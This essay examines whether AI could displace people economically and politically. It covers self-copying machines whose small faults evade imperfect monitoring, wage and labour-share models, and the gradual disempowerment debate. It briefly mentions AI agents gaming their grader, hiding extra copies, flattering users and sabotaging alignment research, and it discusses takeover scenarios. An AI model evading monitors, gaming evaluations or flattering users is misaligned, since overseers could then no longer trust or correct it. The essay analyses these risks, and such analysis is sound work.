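| Machines | Output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

People do best with 100 machines. Beyond that, an extra machine adds less output than replacing it requires, because all the machines share the same electricity.

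The AI in each machine decides how to divide the machine's output. Ely and Szentes describe this AI with a single number, h. The AI turns the first h units of output into new machines, each with a copy of the same AI, and the rest into consumption goods. The firm controls only the electricity, so it can always unplug the machine.

With 100 machines, each gets one unit of electricity and produces two units of output. A machine with an h of 1 makes one replacement and one unit of consumption goods. If machines, electricity and consumption goods all have a price of 1, the firm spends 2 and earns 2, so it breaks even.

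Suppose a copying error gives a few machines an h of 1.01, so that each makes 1.01 copies of itself but only 0.99 units of consumption goods. The outcome depends on what buyers can see.

If buyers understand every AI perfectly, each type of machine can have its own price. If the faulty type sells for nothing, a firm that has one earns 0.99 from its consumption goods but pays 1 for electricity. The firm does better to leave the machine unplugged, so the fault dies out. Transparency makes this outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. If faulty machines also sold for 1, a firm would break even by running one, and the fault would spread.

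If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, faulty machines get the same price and the same electricity as good ones. Each faulty machine leaves 1.01 successors instead of 1, so faulty machines become more common. The only stable outcome is the last row of the table, where 300 machines do nothing but replace themselves. People still own everything, but their machines and electricity are worth nothing because the machines make nothing for people to buy.

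### Why slightly imperfect monitoring fails

Ely and Szentes's main result is that the economy has the same single stable outcome, in which humans consume nothing, even if buyers can monitor machines almost perfectly.

Suppose buyers can see how many copies a machine made, but with an error of up to 0.1 in either direction. A good machine makes one copy, so its reading can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1. A reading above 1.1 can only come from a faulty machine. Suppose people destroy all the copies made by any machine with such a reading, which is the harshest response the model considers. If G(x) is the probability that the error is below x, and a is the largest possible error, the average number of surviving copies is:

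h × G(1 + a − h)

The table shows the result if small errors are more common than large ones, with the probability falling in a straight line to zero at 0.1.

| Extra copies the machine makes | Chance of detection | Surviving copies per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 0.919 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.0009 |

Small faults spread while large ones die out, because shrinking a fault reduces its chance of detection more than its reproductive advantage. A 0.1% fault has a tenth of the reproductive advantage of a 1% fault, but a hundredth of the chance of being detected. A sufficiently small fault will therefore get through, however accurate the monitoring is.

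The result depends on errors near the limit being very rare. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, people would catch a machine with a 1% fault 5% of the time, and one with a 0.1% fault 0.5% of the time. Both kinds of machine would die out if people destroyed the copies. Ely and Szentes exclude this case by assuming that the probability of an error changes smoothly, with no sudden drop to zero at the limit.

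### How much the model leaves out

If faulty machines have a 1% advantage per generation, their ratio to good ones grows by a factor of 2.7 in 100 generations and about 21,000 in 1,000. A fault that began in one machine in a million would still affect only about 2% of machines after 1,000 generations. Those 1,000 generations would take 5,000 years if each is the five-year life of a chip, or 250 to 1,000 years if each is a software version that developers replace every three months to a year.

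Better monitoring slows the spread of faults it can't stop. With errors of up to 0.1, the fastest-spreading fault grows by about 0.5% a generation and takes about 140 generations to double. With errors of up to 0.01, it grows by about 0.005% a generation and takes about 14,000 generations to double. Ely and Szentes show which outcome is stable, but they don't model how long the economy would take to reach it.

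Real buyers would also have more ways to detect a fault. In the model, buyers judge a machine from one noisy reading of the machine that made it. A buyer who kept records on thousands of machines with the same software could average out most of the noise. Engineers can also catch ordinary copying errors without understanding the software, by checking that the copy is identical to the original. This check wouldn't work for retraining, where the new version is supposed to be different. And an AI system that hid its extra copies could spread much faster than one with a random fault.

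The model has no government, and nobody in it can rewrite the software. In the example, people would lose a third of their consumption by the time the number of machines had doubled. They would surely notice, even if they couldn't tell which machines were at fault, and could then ration electricity or go back to an older design. The catastrophe happens only if people keep supplying electricity for a very long time while getting less and less in return. The model is therefore most useful as a warning against relying on prices alone.

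### Why people might keep well-paid work

People in Ely and Szentes's model live on income from property, but most real people depend on wages. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, 2024, republished 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything.

His argument uses comparative advantage, the principle that people should do what they are best at relative to the other things they could do. Suppose an hour-long medical appointment is worth $1,000 with an AI doctor and $200 with a human one. The computing power the AI needs for the appointment could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would waste $1,000, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient.

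Smith argues that cheaper computing wouldn't change this, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for AI. As long as computing power is limited, some work will be worth leaving to people. They might also earn more for it, since very rich customers would hardly notice paying $300 for a haircut.

The argument holds only if something limits AI without equally limiting people. Computing power is such a limit, but energy and land are not, because people need both. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed after motor vehicles arrived because people had more profitable uses for the land and labour that horses required. Smith therefore supports legal limits on how much energy and land data centres can take. He also notes that chip factories are extremely expensive, so computing power may remain scarce even when energy is plentiful.

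### What would happen to wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a less hopeful conclusion about pay. He assumes that AI becomes able to do all useful work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He divides work into "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and "supplementary" work, possibly including hospitality and the arts, which does not.

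If AI did only some kinds of bottleneck work, the economy would produce ever more of those kinds but a fixed amount of the others. Extra computing power would then be most useful in the work still left to people, so AI would eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. People could still do bottleneck work too, or do supplementary work that wasn't worth the computing power. Restrepo notes that comparative advantage doesn't require both sides to specialise. A large country trading with a small one may produce both goods itself, and its costs then set the prices.

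Wages would therefore have a ceiling. If it takes $30 of computing power to replace an hour of a bricklayer's work, nobody will pay the bricklayer more than $30. In Restrepo's model the value of computing power settles at a constant level, because there is always more useful work for it to do. Wages settle too, while the economy continues to grow, so the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for work, approaches zero. Once AI does some of all bottleneck work, it can be no larger than:

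human computing power / (human + machine computing power)

Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. On those estimates, eight billion brains have 80,000 to 8 million times the computing power of all the machines. If the machines' computing power doubled every year, it would equal that of the brains in 16 to 23 years, and the ceiling on the labour share would then be 50%. This is only a rough guide, because AI may need far more or far less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

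The total paid in wages would still be at least as high as before AI. Restrepo argues that workers could set up a zone without AI and produce exactly what they used to. In a competitive economy, they would join the AI economy only if they earned at least as much there. Individual workers could still lose, especially if a breakthrough suddenly made their skill easy to replace. The change would be more gradual if AI could already do the work but computing power was scarce.

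The argument fails if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land. The zone without AI would then have to compete with AI for it. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), by Matthew Barnett, develops this case with a standard production function. With exponents chosen for illustration, output is:

Y = A × L^0.6 × K^0.3 × W^0.1

Here A is technology, L is labour (human and machine), K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The wage is the extra output from one more worker, which falls as L grows. If AI multiplies labour by 1,000 and nothing else changes, wages fall by 94%. If capital also grows 1,000-fold, wages fall by half, because the amount of land stays the same. Doubling A would offset that halving.

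Barnett expects technology to keep wages up, possibly for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, which seems physically impossible. Once progress stops, more AI workers would keep pushing wages down. When only people work, wages can't stay below the cost of living for long, because the workforce shrinks. If AI can do the same work, wages can fall to the cost of running it. Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below what a person needs to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

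Barnett thinks technology is still far from its physical limits, so those limits can't support the 20-year figure. That forecast depends on AI workers multiplying much faster than factories and roads, even though AI would also help to build factories and roads. Restrepo, by contrast, expects AI to increase the supply of energy and usable land enough to limit any fall in wages. Both assume AI that can replace people in all work, which today's AI falls well short of.

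Customers might also prefer to buy some things from people. If they had all the machine-made goods they wanted, they might spend most of any extra income on human nurses or musicians, which would keep the labour share high. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* considers this possibility but concludes that the share will probably approach zero. It also points out that a few star entertainers could keep the labour share up while typical wages became tiny relative to the economy.

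Less extreme AI would affect workers unevenly. In the most dramatic scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the AI company Anthropic, national output in 2030 is 32% higher. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than without AI, and wages in other occupations grow faster than without it.

### Income that doesn't come from work

People can live well without wages if they have other income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation would probably make most people vastly better off even as wages collapsed, because people also earn income from investments. The three run Mechanize, a company trying to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in this conclusion.

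Income from property or government payments would also let people decide what machines produce. If pensioners who own shares in a robot company spend their dividends on holidays, robots will build hotels. The economy can serve people whose work isn't needed, as it already serves pensioners, but it will mostly serve whoever has the money.

According to Federal Reserve figures, the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine tenths of the company shares that households hold, and the poorer half own about 1%. Suppose national income grows tenfold while total wages fall slightly. Suppose also that the poorer half of the population gets 1% of capital income and half of all wages, which is a generous assumption about wages.

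| | Now | After automation | With a 10% tax on capital income, shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Capital income before tax | 40 | 950 | 950 |
| Income of the poorer half | 30.4 | 34.5 | 81 |

Without the tax, the poorer half would be 13% richer, but their share of national income would fall from 30% to 3.5%. They could easily end up worse off, because they would be bidding for homes and land against people whose incomes had grown far more. The tax would more than double their income, but they would depend on a government continuing to collect it.

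Concentrated ownership has mattered less for income so far because most income has come from work. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, writes that capital's share of income in developed countries has historically been 20% to 40%. He and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have argued that labour's share will fall to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital is "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht (2026) responds in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that this argument combines many separate issues, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax.

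Ownership could also pass from people to machines. Smith worries that AI may one day successfully demand to own its means of production. Its profits would then no longer go to people, and the AI could spend them on things that benefit no one.

### The labour share so far

Workers' share of American income is at a record low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share in businesses outside farming at 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income. On that measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

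AI may have contributed to the decline in the labour share, but most of the decline came before AI. Haver Analytics, using another definition, calculates that the share fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022. It suggests computers may have caused some of that fall, but concludes from figures up to early 2026 that the further fall many people expect from AI "hasn't happened yet".

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, workers' average hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. When pay grows more slowly than productivity, the labour share of income usually falls, whether or not AI caused the productivity growth.

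### Spending, electricity and land

Investment in AI is growing much faster than pay. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) reports in *Financing the AI Buildout* that capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be more than the companies' operations bring in. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast that capital spending by nine American and Chinese companies will reach $957 billion in 2026 and exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027.

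Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that 183 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity could be complete by 2032. Building it, along with work on later projects, would cost an average of 3.6% of national output a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railway or electrification booms took. Delays or a lack of financing could lower these figures.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres of all kinds used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, up from 1.9% in 2018. If 183 gigawatts of data centres ran at full power all year, they would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours, slightly more than all American homes use now.

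The effect on household electricity prices depends on whether the grid has spare capacity. In a 2025 study, the same laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that American states where demand grew most between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases, probably because utilities could spread the fixed costs of the grid over more customers. But new demand can raise prices where power is scarce. PJM runs the grid for about 67 million people, mostly in the eastern United States, and pays power stations to be available when needed. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to these payments for 2025–26, bringing them to $14.7 billion. Households pay part of that through their bills. Both findings predate most of the 2026 building boom.

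Land is much less scarce than power for now. Meta's campus in Louisiana covers about 2,250 acres and was originally planned for about 2 gigawatts. At that density, 183 gigawatts would take about 200,000 acres, or roughly 0.01% of US land, not counting power stations. Sites with good grid connections can still be scarce. Barnett's worry about food concerns a far larger AI population.

### Machines that serve nobody

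A data centre that takes electricity from households can still serve people. If it runs a chatbot that a student pays for, the resources have moved from some people to others. Much of the activity may involve people only indirectly, as when an insurer's AI agent buys data from another company's agent and the insurer's customers ultimately pay for it.

AI also uses resources to develop more AI, which can resemble what the self-copying machines do. But in the example economy, half of all output goes into new machines even when people are as well off as possible, so high investment doesn't show that machines have stopped serving people. Today's investors expect human customers to pay them back eventually, and if those customers don't appear, investors will lose money and have a reason to stop. In Ely and Szentes's model, by contrast, self-copying machines spread because prices don't fully penalise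 them.

None of the figures on wages, investment or electricity separates AI use that people want from AI use that benefits nobody, so they can't be used to tell whether the second kind is growing. One small example of the second kind is the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that spent much of their effort on the system that graded them, a use of computing power that no customer wanted. But OpenAI was paying for the evaluation and could turn it off. There would be evidence of a lasting shift to machines if AI systems kept acquiring chips and electricity after the people paying for them had stopped benefiting.

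## Whether institutions come to serve AI systems

If AI systems kept acquiring chips and electricity without benefiting anyone, a government could ration the electricity, or a company's directors could cancel the chip order. These safeguards depend on governments and companies still acting for people. Some researchers expect competition to make that less likely, even if every AI system does what its operator wants.

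### What "serving AI" could mean

Suppose a company's lobbyist persuades a town's planning office to approve a data centre that residents oppose. The office is serving the people who own the AI, much as officials once served railway owners.

If the office later accepts only applications that its AI software can read, it will have adapted its procedures to AI, as cities rebuilt their streets for cars. Residents may get faster decisions, but without AI of their own they may find it hard to object to a building.

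An institution could also end up pursuing ends that no person wants. For example, a town's planning office might use software that scores each plan for "efficient land use", and developers' AI systems might learn to design buildings with high scores. The town could then fill with buildings that residents hate and developers struggle to sell. This might go on for years if nobody in the office understood the scoring any more and the town's budget depended on planning fees.

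Companies' influence over governments is easy to document, but it is much harder to find an institution that serves AI systems at the expense of everyone, including the systems' owners.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Most accounts of people losing control to AI involve a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower route, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each. No AI system has to seek power. The argument runs roughly as follows:

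1. Institutions serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI could take over those roles, so institutions would no longer need people.
3. Competition punishes firms and states that keep people in charge when AI would be faster or cheaper.
4. The economy, the state and culture affect one another, so people who lose influence over one find it harder to keep influence over the others.
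5. People could therefore lose influence over all three, perhaps for good.

The argument depends heavily on the claim about need. A worker can buy coffee because she earns money, and she earns money because somebody needs her work. People rarely notice how much being needed protects them, because every society so far has needed its people. Kulveit and colleagues think a state's need for its citizens may do more than elections to make it serve their interests.

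They apply the same reasoning to culture. In the past, an ideology that destroyed the communities holding it would die out with them, but one that AI systems spread among themselves would not have this limit. A small early example of AI carrying a cultural pattern is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. People wrote about Sydney so much that it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring it out in models from other companies.

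Because the three systems are linked, solving a problem in one can create a problem in another. Suppose AI ends most paid work, and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income. People can still pay their bills, but they now rely on the government for their income, and the government no longer relies on them for taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, and may get richer, but have less and less control over what happens. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools than ever for making and sharing their art but little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, energy or basic freedoms while the economy around them booms.

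David Duvenaud, one of the paper's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that the comfortable stage could last a long time. He thinks the danger would come later, once the machine economy had grown so much that people had to compete with machines for scarce land or energy. Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70% to 80%, but admits that he has no decisive argument against the possibility that people keep a small share of the wealth forever.

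According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), handing decisions to AI makes disempowerment permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of getting their influence back. Governments already let central banks set interest rates, for example, but a parliament can still change a central bank's instructions.

### Whether governments serve people because they need them

States that rely on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, are the closest existing test of the first premise. Their governments can pay for soldiers and services without taxing citizens much. If governments serve people because they need tax revenue, oil should make governments less responsive.

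Many studies have found that dictatorships with more oil are less likely to become democracies. Haber and Menaldo (2011) disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They pointed out that countries with oil differ from others in many ways, so they followed each country over time instead, using data going back to 1800. They found no sign that oil or minerals held democracy back.

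In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, countries that produced at least $100 of oil per person each year became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. From 1980 to 2002, the other countries became democracies more than twice as often. When they counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, the gap was fivefold.

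They attribute the change to who received the oil money. Until the 1970s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies, and could fund themselves from the proceeds. If this explanation is right, AI would free governments from depending on their citizens only where governments collect much of the income from it. Where AI companies keep the profits, governments may come to depend on the companies instead.

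Haber and Menaldo examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources and judged that 45 of them had benefited politically or been unaffected, because most became more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross reply that the rest of the world was democratizing faster.

Comparing towns within one country avoids many of the differences between states. In *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, Martínez (2016) studied Colombian towns whose income rose for reasons outside their control. Some collected more property tax because officials had updated the land register, and others received more oil royalties because the world price had risen. Extra tax money improved local public services more than extra royalties did. One possible reason is that people watch public money more closely when it comes from their own taxes.

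This evidence supports the premise, but it mostly concerns dictatorships that stay dictatorships. An earlier draft by Haber and Menaldo did not find that dependence on oil and minerals undermines democracy. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) cites Norway's petroleum fund, among other cases, to show that a capable state can turn concentrated profits into public wealth.

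Another case in that paper is Abu Dhabi, where citizens share in the wealth but can't vote out their rulers. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) warns that governments funded by taxes on AI would stop looking after their people, and supports this by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and have extensive public services. People there have income without much political power, which is closer to relative disempowerment.

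Oil states are also only a partial test of the premise, because they still need people to run their offices and police their streets. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. A government with automated forces would not face that risk. AI could therefore weaken people's influence over the state more than oil has.

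Governments already serve many people whose work they don't need. Retired people in rich democracies receive generous pensions, largely because they vote. Elections can therefore protect people whose work isn't needed, at least where most other adults still work.

### How much authority firms have handed to AI

Firms can use AI to save labour, for example by having it draft contracts, or give it authority, for example by letting it decide which contracts to sign. Surveys of AI adoption don't separate these uses, so a firm counts as an adopter whether it uses AI to correct spelling or to choose its suppliers.

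Some of the best figures on how people supervise AI agents come from software development. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it work without their approval of each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have changed how they supervised it rather than stopped supervising it. In a broader sample of actions by AI agents, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

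These figures come from one company's customers and predate the much stronger models of late 2026, so people have probably delegated more since. They also provide little evidence about decisions that shape a whole firm, such as whom to hire or what to build.

People can delegate more of their private lives to AI than they would want to. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for cases where the AI could distort someone's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. They were more common when the conversation was about relationships, and users tended to rate them highly. The paper suggests that competition could spread this problem, because teams of people and AI may outperform people working alone even when the AI has shifted the team's work away from what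 its members value.

The third premise also requires firms that keep people in charge to lose out to competitors. Competition only weakly weeds out the less efficient ones among established firms, so a company with slow human managers could survive for decades. The pressure is much stronger where success depends on speed, as in some financial trading, which was largely automated long before chatbots.

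Firms might also lose the ability to take decisions back from AI. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates public institutions in which officials who rarely make decisions lose the skill, which makes it more sensible to bypass them next time. In the simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a right to contest decisions. These timescales depend on assumptions about how fast skills decay, so they aren't forecasts. But the loop is plausible, given that the Polish doctors who had begun using AI found fewer growths without it than they had before.

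### What AI companies get from politics

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to use their money to influence governments, and then to profit further from the resulting policies. The tobacco industry did the same for decades, shaping both laws and public attitudes.

AI companies have increased their political spending. OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying the US federal government in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Leading the Future, a campaign group that favours light regulation of AI, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

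Governments also subsidise the industry through tax exemptions. The watchdog Good Jobs First reported in April 2025 that at least ten American states were each losing more than $100 million a year in tax revenue to data centres. Virginia's legislative auditors put the cost of that state's exemption at $928 million in the 2023 financial year. States offer these exemptions partly because they compete with one another for investment, so the exemptions fit the premise about rivals better than the lobbying figures do.

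AI companies don't always get the policies they want, and they don't all want the same ones. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for stronger safeguards.

This spending serves companies and the people who own or run them. It would be evidence that governments serve AI systems themselves only if the companies' leaders could no longer choose what to lobby for, or if the resulting policies hurt those leaders too.

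### Why leaders would give up their own power

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts that most people could lose influence once states no longer need their work. But in his main objection, he asks how the same process would disempower the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful countries.

If developers have solved alignment, these leaders will have AI advisers that tell them the truth, including about where competition is taking them. Davidson expects the leaders to want such advice and act on it. There are few leaders, they deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate and check that everyone keeps their agreements. Davidson estimates that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe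 caused by misaligned AI.

He also doubts the economic part of the argument. People who own the machines would still receive the income from them, and governments could tax anything AI systems earned for themselves. People with money would still decide which films and books succeed, even if AI made all of them. People harmed by AI content would visibly do worse, so others would be less likely to copy them.

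Davidson also does not think handing decisions to AI has to be bad. A well-aligned system might govern more competently and less selfishly than people do, in which case keeping people in charge could be like letting a ten-year-old make important decisions. The process would also be gradual, so people could respond to problems as they appeared, with far better AI to help them.

Whether leaders could agree to keep control depends partly on how much a head start is worth. Suppose two leaders each get a payoff of 3 a year while both keep people in charge of important decisions. If only one hands those decisions to AI, that leader gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both do, competition leaves each with 1.

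If the other leader can retaliate a year later, a leader who breaks the agreement gets 5 in the first year and 1 in each later year. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if the contest always has at least a 50% chance of continuing for another year. But if one year's head start creates a permanent lead, the leader who breaks the agreement gets 5 every year, and expecting future dealings can't make keeping it worthwhile. AI that makes cheating easy to detect would therefore strengthen Davidson's argument, while very fast AI progress would weaken it.

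Davidson himself sketches the most convincing version of the opposing view. In his scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. The AI is mildly misaligned but doesn't seek power. People prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and they adopt beliefs that excuse handing over more control. The sensible minority use AI less, so they own a shrinking share of the economy. No small group could end this process by agreeing to stop.

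But he suspects that mild misalignment would not last. If AI is aligned enough to help with alignment research, millions of copies should soon improve its alignment. If it sabotages that research, the danger is an ordinary AI takeover.

### Whether ownership would keep people in control

Kulveit replied to objections of this kind in a February 2025 post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. He compared many of them to a shell game, because each answer can sound reasonable while moving the hard part of the problem somewhere else. For example, someone might say that people will keep their economic power because the state will redistribute income. If asked why the state would do so, they say that voters will insist, and if asked what will shape voters' opinions, they point to something else.

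This complaint is fair against answers that rely on an institution without explaining what would keep it serving people. For instance, *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that considers corporations run by AI, answers the worry about disempowerment by noting that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. But the post doesn't refute Davidson, because he says who would act and why it would be in their interest.

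Beren Millidge challenges the claim about ownership more directly in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). Before the industrial revolution, European aristocrats owned most of the land and dominated politics, so they should have been ideally placed to own the new factories and railways. Yet within two centuries they had lost most of their relative power, in many countries without violence.

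Millidge thinks owners of today's capital could fail in similar ways. They may not recognise the most valuable new assets, or may be unable to buy into them. Fast-growing firms can also finance themselves, as many early industrialists did by reinvesting the profits from one mill. If the original owners capture 99% of the value in each round of growth, their share of the economy halves after about 69 rounds, or after about seven if they capture 90%. Faster growth shortens each round, so their share would halve sooner.

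The comparison is incomplete because the aristocrats lost ground to other people. For people in general to lose ground to AI systems in the same way, those systems would have to own property, or at least control money that no person can reclaim. Millidge acknowledges that companies have little direct reason to build AI independent of them. He expects such systems to come from mistakes, hostile people, or firms giving AI slightly more autonomy each year.

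Millidge's point about control holds even if AI owns nothing. Shareholders already have little say over what managers do, because managers know far more about the company and care more about each decision. Owners of a company run by AI would know even less, and might collect dividends for decades without being able to change what the company does. Millidge still expects most people to live better during this period, and to keep political power for longer than economic power.

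Duvenaud adds the example of kings, who once owned everything and became figureheads. But in Britain, Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649 and James II lost his throne in 1688, so later monarchs had good reason to give way. On that reading, the history of monarchy looks more like a series of takeovers than gradual disempowerment.

### Whether personal AI representatives would help

If powerful institutions have AI working for them, one response is to give every person an AI representative too. It could read contracts, follow politics and negotiate on its owner's behalf. Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that this would help but not be enough, because companies and states would have better representatives.

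Someone who sues a large company already faces a stronger legal team. But the company's lawyers are human, so a clever opponent can sometimes beat them. If each side's skill depends on how much computing power it can buy, that chance could disappear. The company's AI systems could also share information and follow one strategy, while the systems of a million customers would pursue different aims.

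Customers' AI representatives might be able to organise, though, perhaps more easily than their owners could. They could agree in an afternoon on a boycott that a million people could never meet to arrange. Researchers could now test how AI systems of unequal ability bargain with each other, but Kulveit says his group had to cut back such experiments for lack of money. In the meantime, he thinks people need a state committed to protecting their power, which again raises the question of why it would stay committed.

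### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues leaves out how societies react. It includes feedback that worsens disempowerment but hardly any that would slow it. People in the scenario put up little resistance as they lose their influence.

Judging by history, people would fight if institutions came to serve AI systems. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and won limits on its use. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. People also tend to push back when they feel something is restricting their freedom, which psychologists call reactance.

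Resistance would probably differ between countries. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while the Chinese government controls both companies and public debate. Early decisions could last a long time. In 1846, for example, the British parliament settled a dispute between railway companies by choosing a standard track width, which later became hard to change. Jedlička therefore expects several futures instead of one worldwide decline.

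He doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. Some people would side with AI, because they worked in the industry or had grown attached to AI companions. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers of 1811 and 1812, and the textile industry mechanised anyway.

Duvenaud thinks unrest could even speed up disempowerment. If 30% or 40% of adults had no job, plenty of time to protest and AI to help them organise, governments might restrict protest to keep order. Governments would also have less to lose by doing so, since they would no longer need people to move freely and go to work. This answers the objection that the scenario ignores conflict, but it assumes that governments would win.

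### Observations that would tell the views apart

These views make different predictions about who will still be able to change course:

| | Everyone loses influence (Kulveit and colleagues) | A few people gain control (Davidson) | Conflict changes the outcome (Jedlička) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of companies and states | Approve AI decisions they can't reverse | Can reverse them, and do when it suits them | Reverse some under public pressure |
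| Harmful uses of AI | Continue after leaders want them to stop | Continue only if they don't hurt leaders | Provoke strikes, bans or revolts |
| Different countries | Become more alike as they compete | Fall under the influence of a few | Take different paths |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how much of what people read and watch comes mainly from AI. Duvenaud has described plans for an index of disempowerment. These would measure how much people had delegated, but Davidson expects a great deal of delegation too.

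A more useful test is whether people can take back the authority they have given to AI systems. A company could return a decision such as choosing suppliers to its staff for a month, and a government could do the same with benefit claims. If the staff managed, perhaps slowly and with some losses, the delegation would still be reversible. If they couldn't, or if no manager dared to try because rivals would pull ahead, that would support Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

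Researchers could also repeat Martínez's comparison using government revenue from AI. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, got nearly a third of its local revenue from them in 2023. If counties like this began to neglect schools or ignore residents' complaints more than similar counties that rely on taxes from households, that would directly support the first premise. Otherwise, elections would seem to protect residents even where the government depends much less on their taxes.

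## How rules and agreements change what competition rewards

Laws, contracts and agreements can change which conduct is profitable without ending competition. Suppose two call centres use AI to score their staff. One spends £2 per worker a day, which includes having managers check every score that would cut someone's pay. The other skips the checks and spends £1, so it can undercut the first. Now suppose a law requires the checks, with a fine of £3 per worker for each day an inspector finds them missing. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the firm that skips the checks spends £2.50 on average, including fines. The firms still compete on cost, but the one that checks is now cheaper. If inspectors catch fewer than a third of violations, skipping the checks is cheaper again.

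### Children in the textile mills

British textile mills in the early nineteenth century employed tens of thousands of children. According to the economist Tuttle, many owners claimed they needed children to keep their products competitive. An owner who replaced them with adults would have paid higher wages while rivals kept employing children.

Parliament restricted children's work in 1802 and 1819, but EBSCO's *Factory Act* says these laws had no enforcement mechanism. The 1833 act banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited the working week to 48 hours for those aged nine to twelve. It was also the first to provide for salaried inspectors, according to *Origins of the Factory Acts*.

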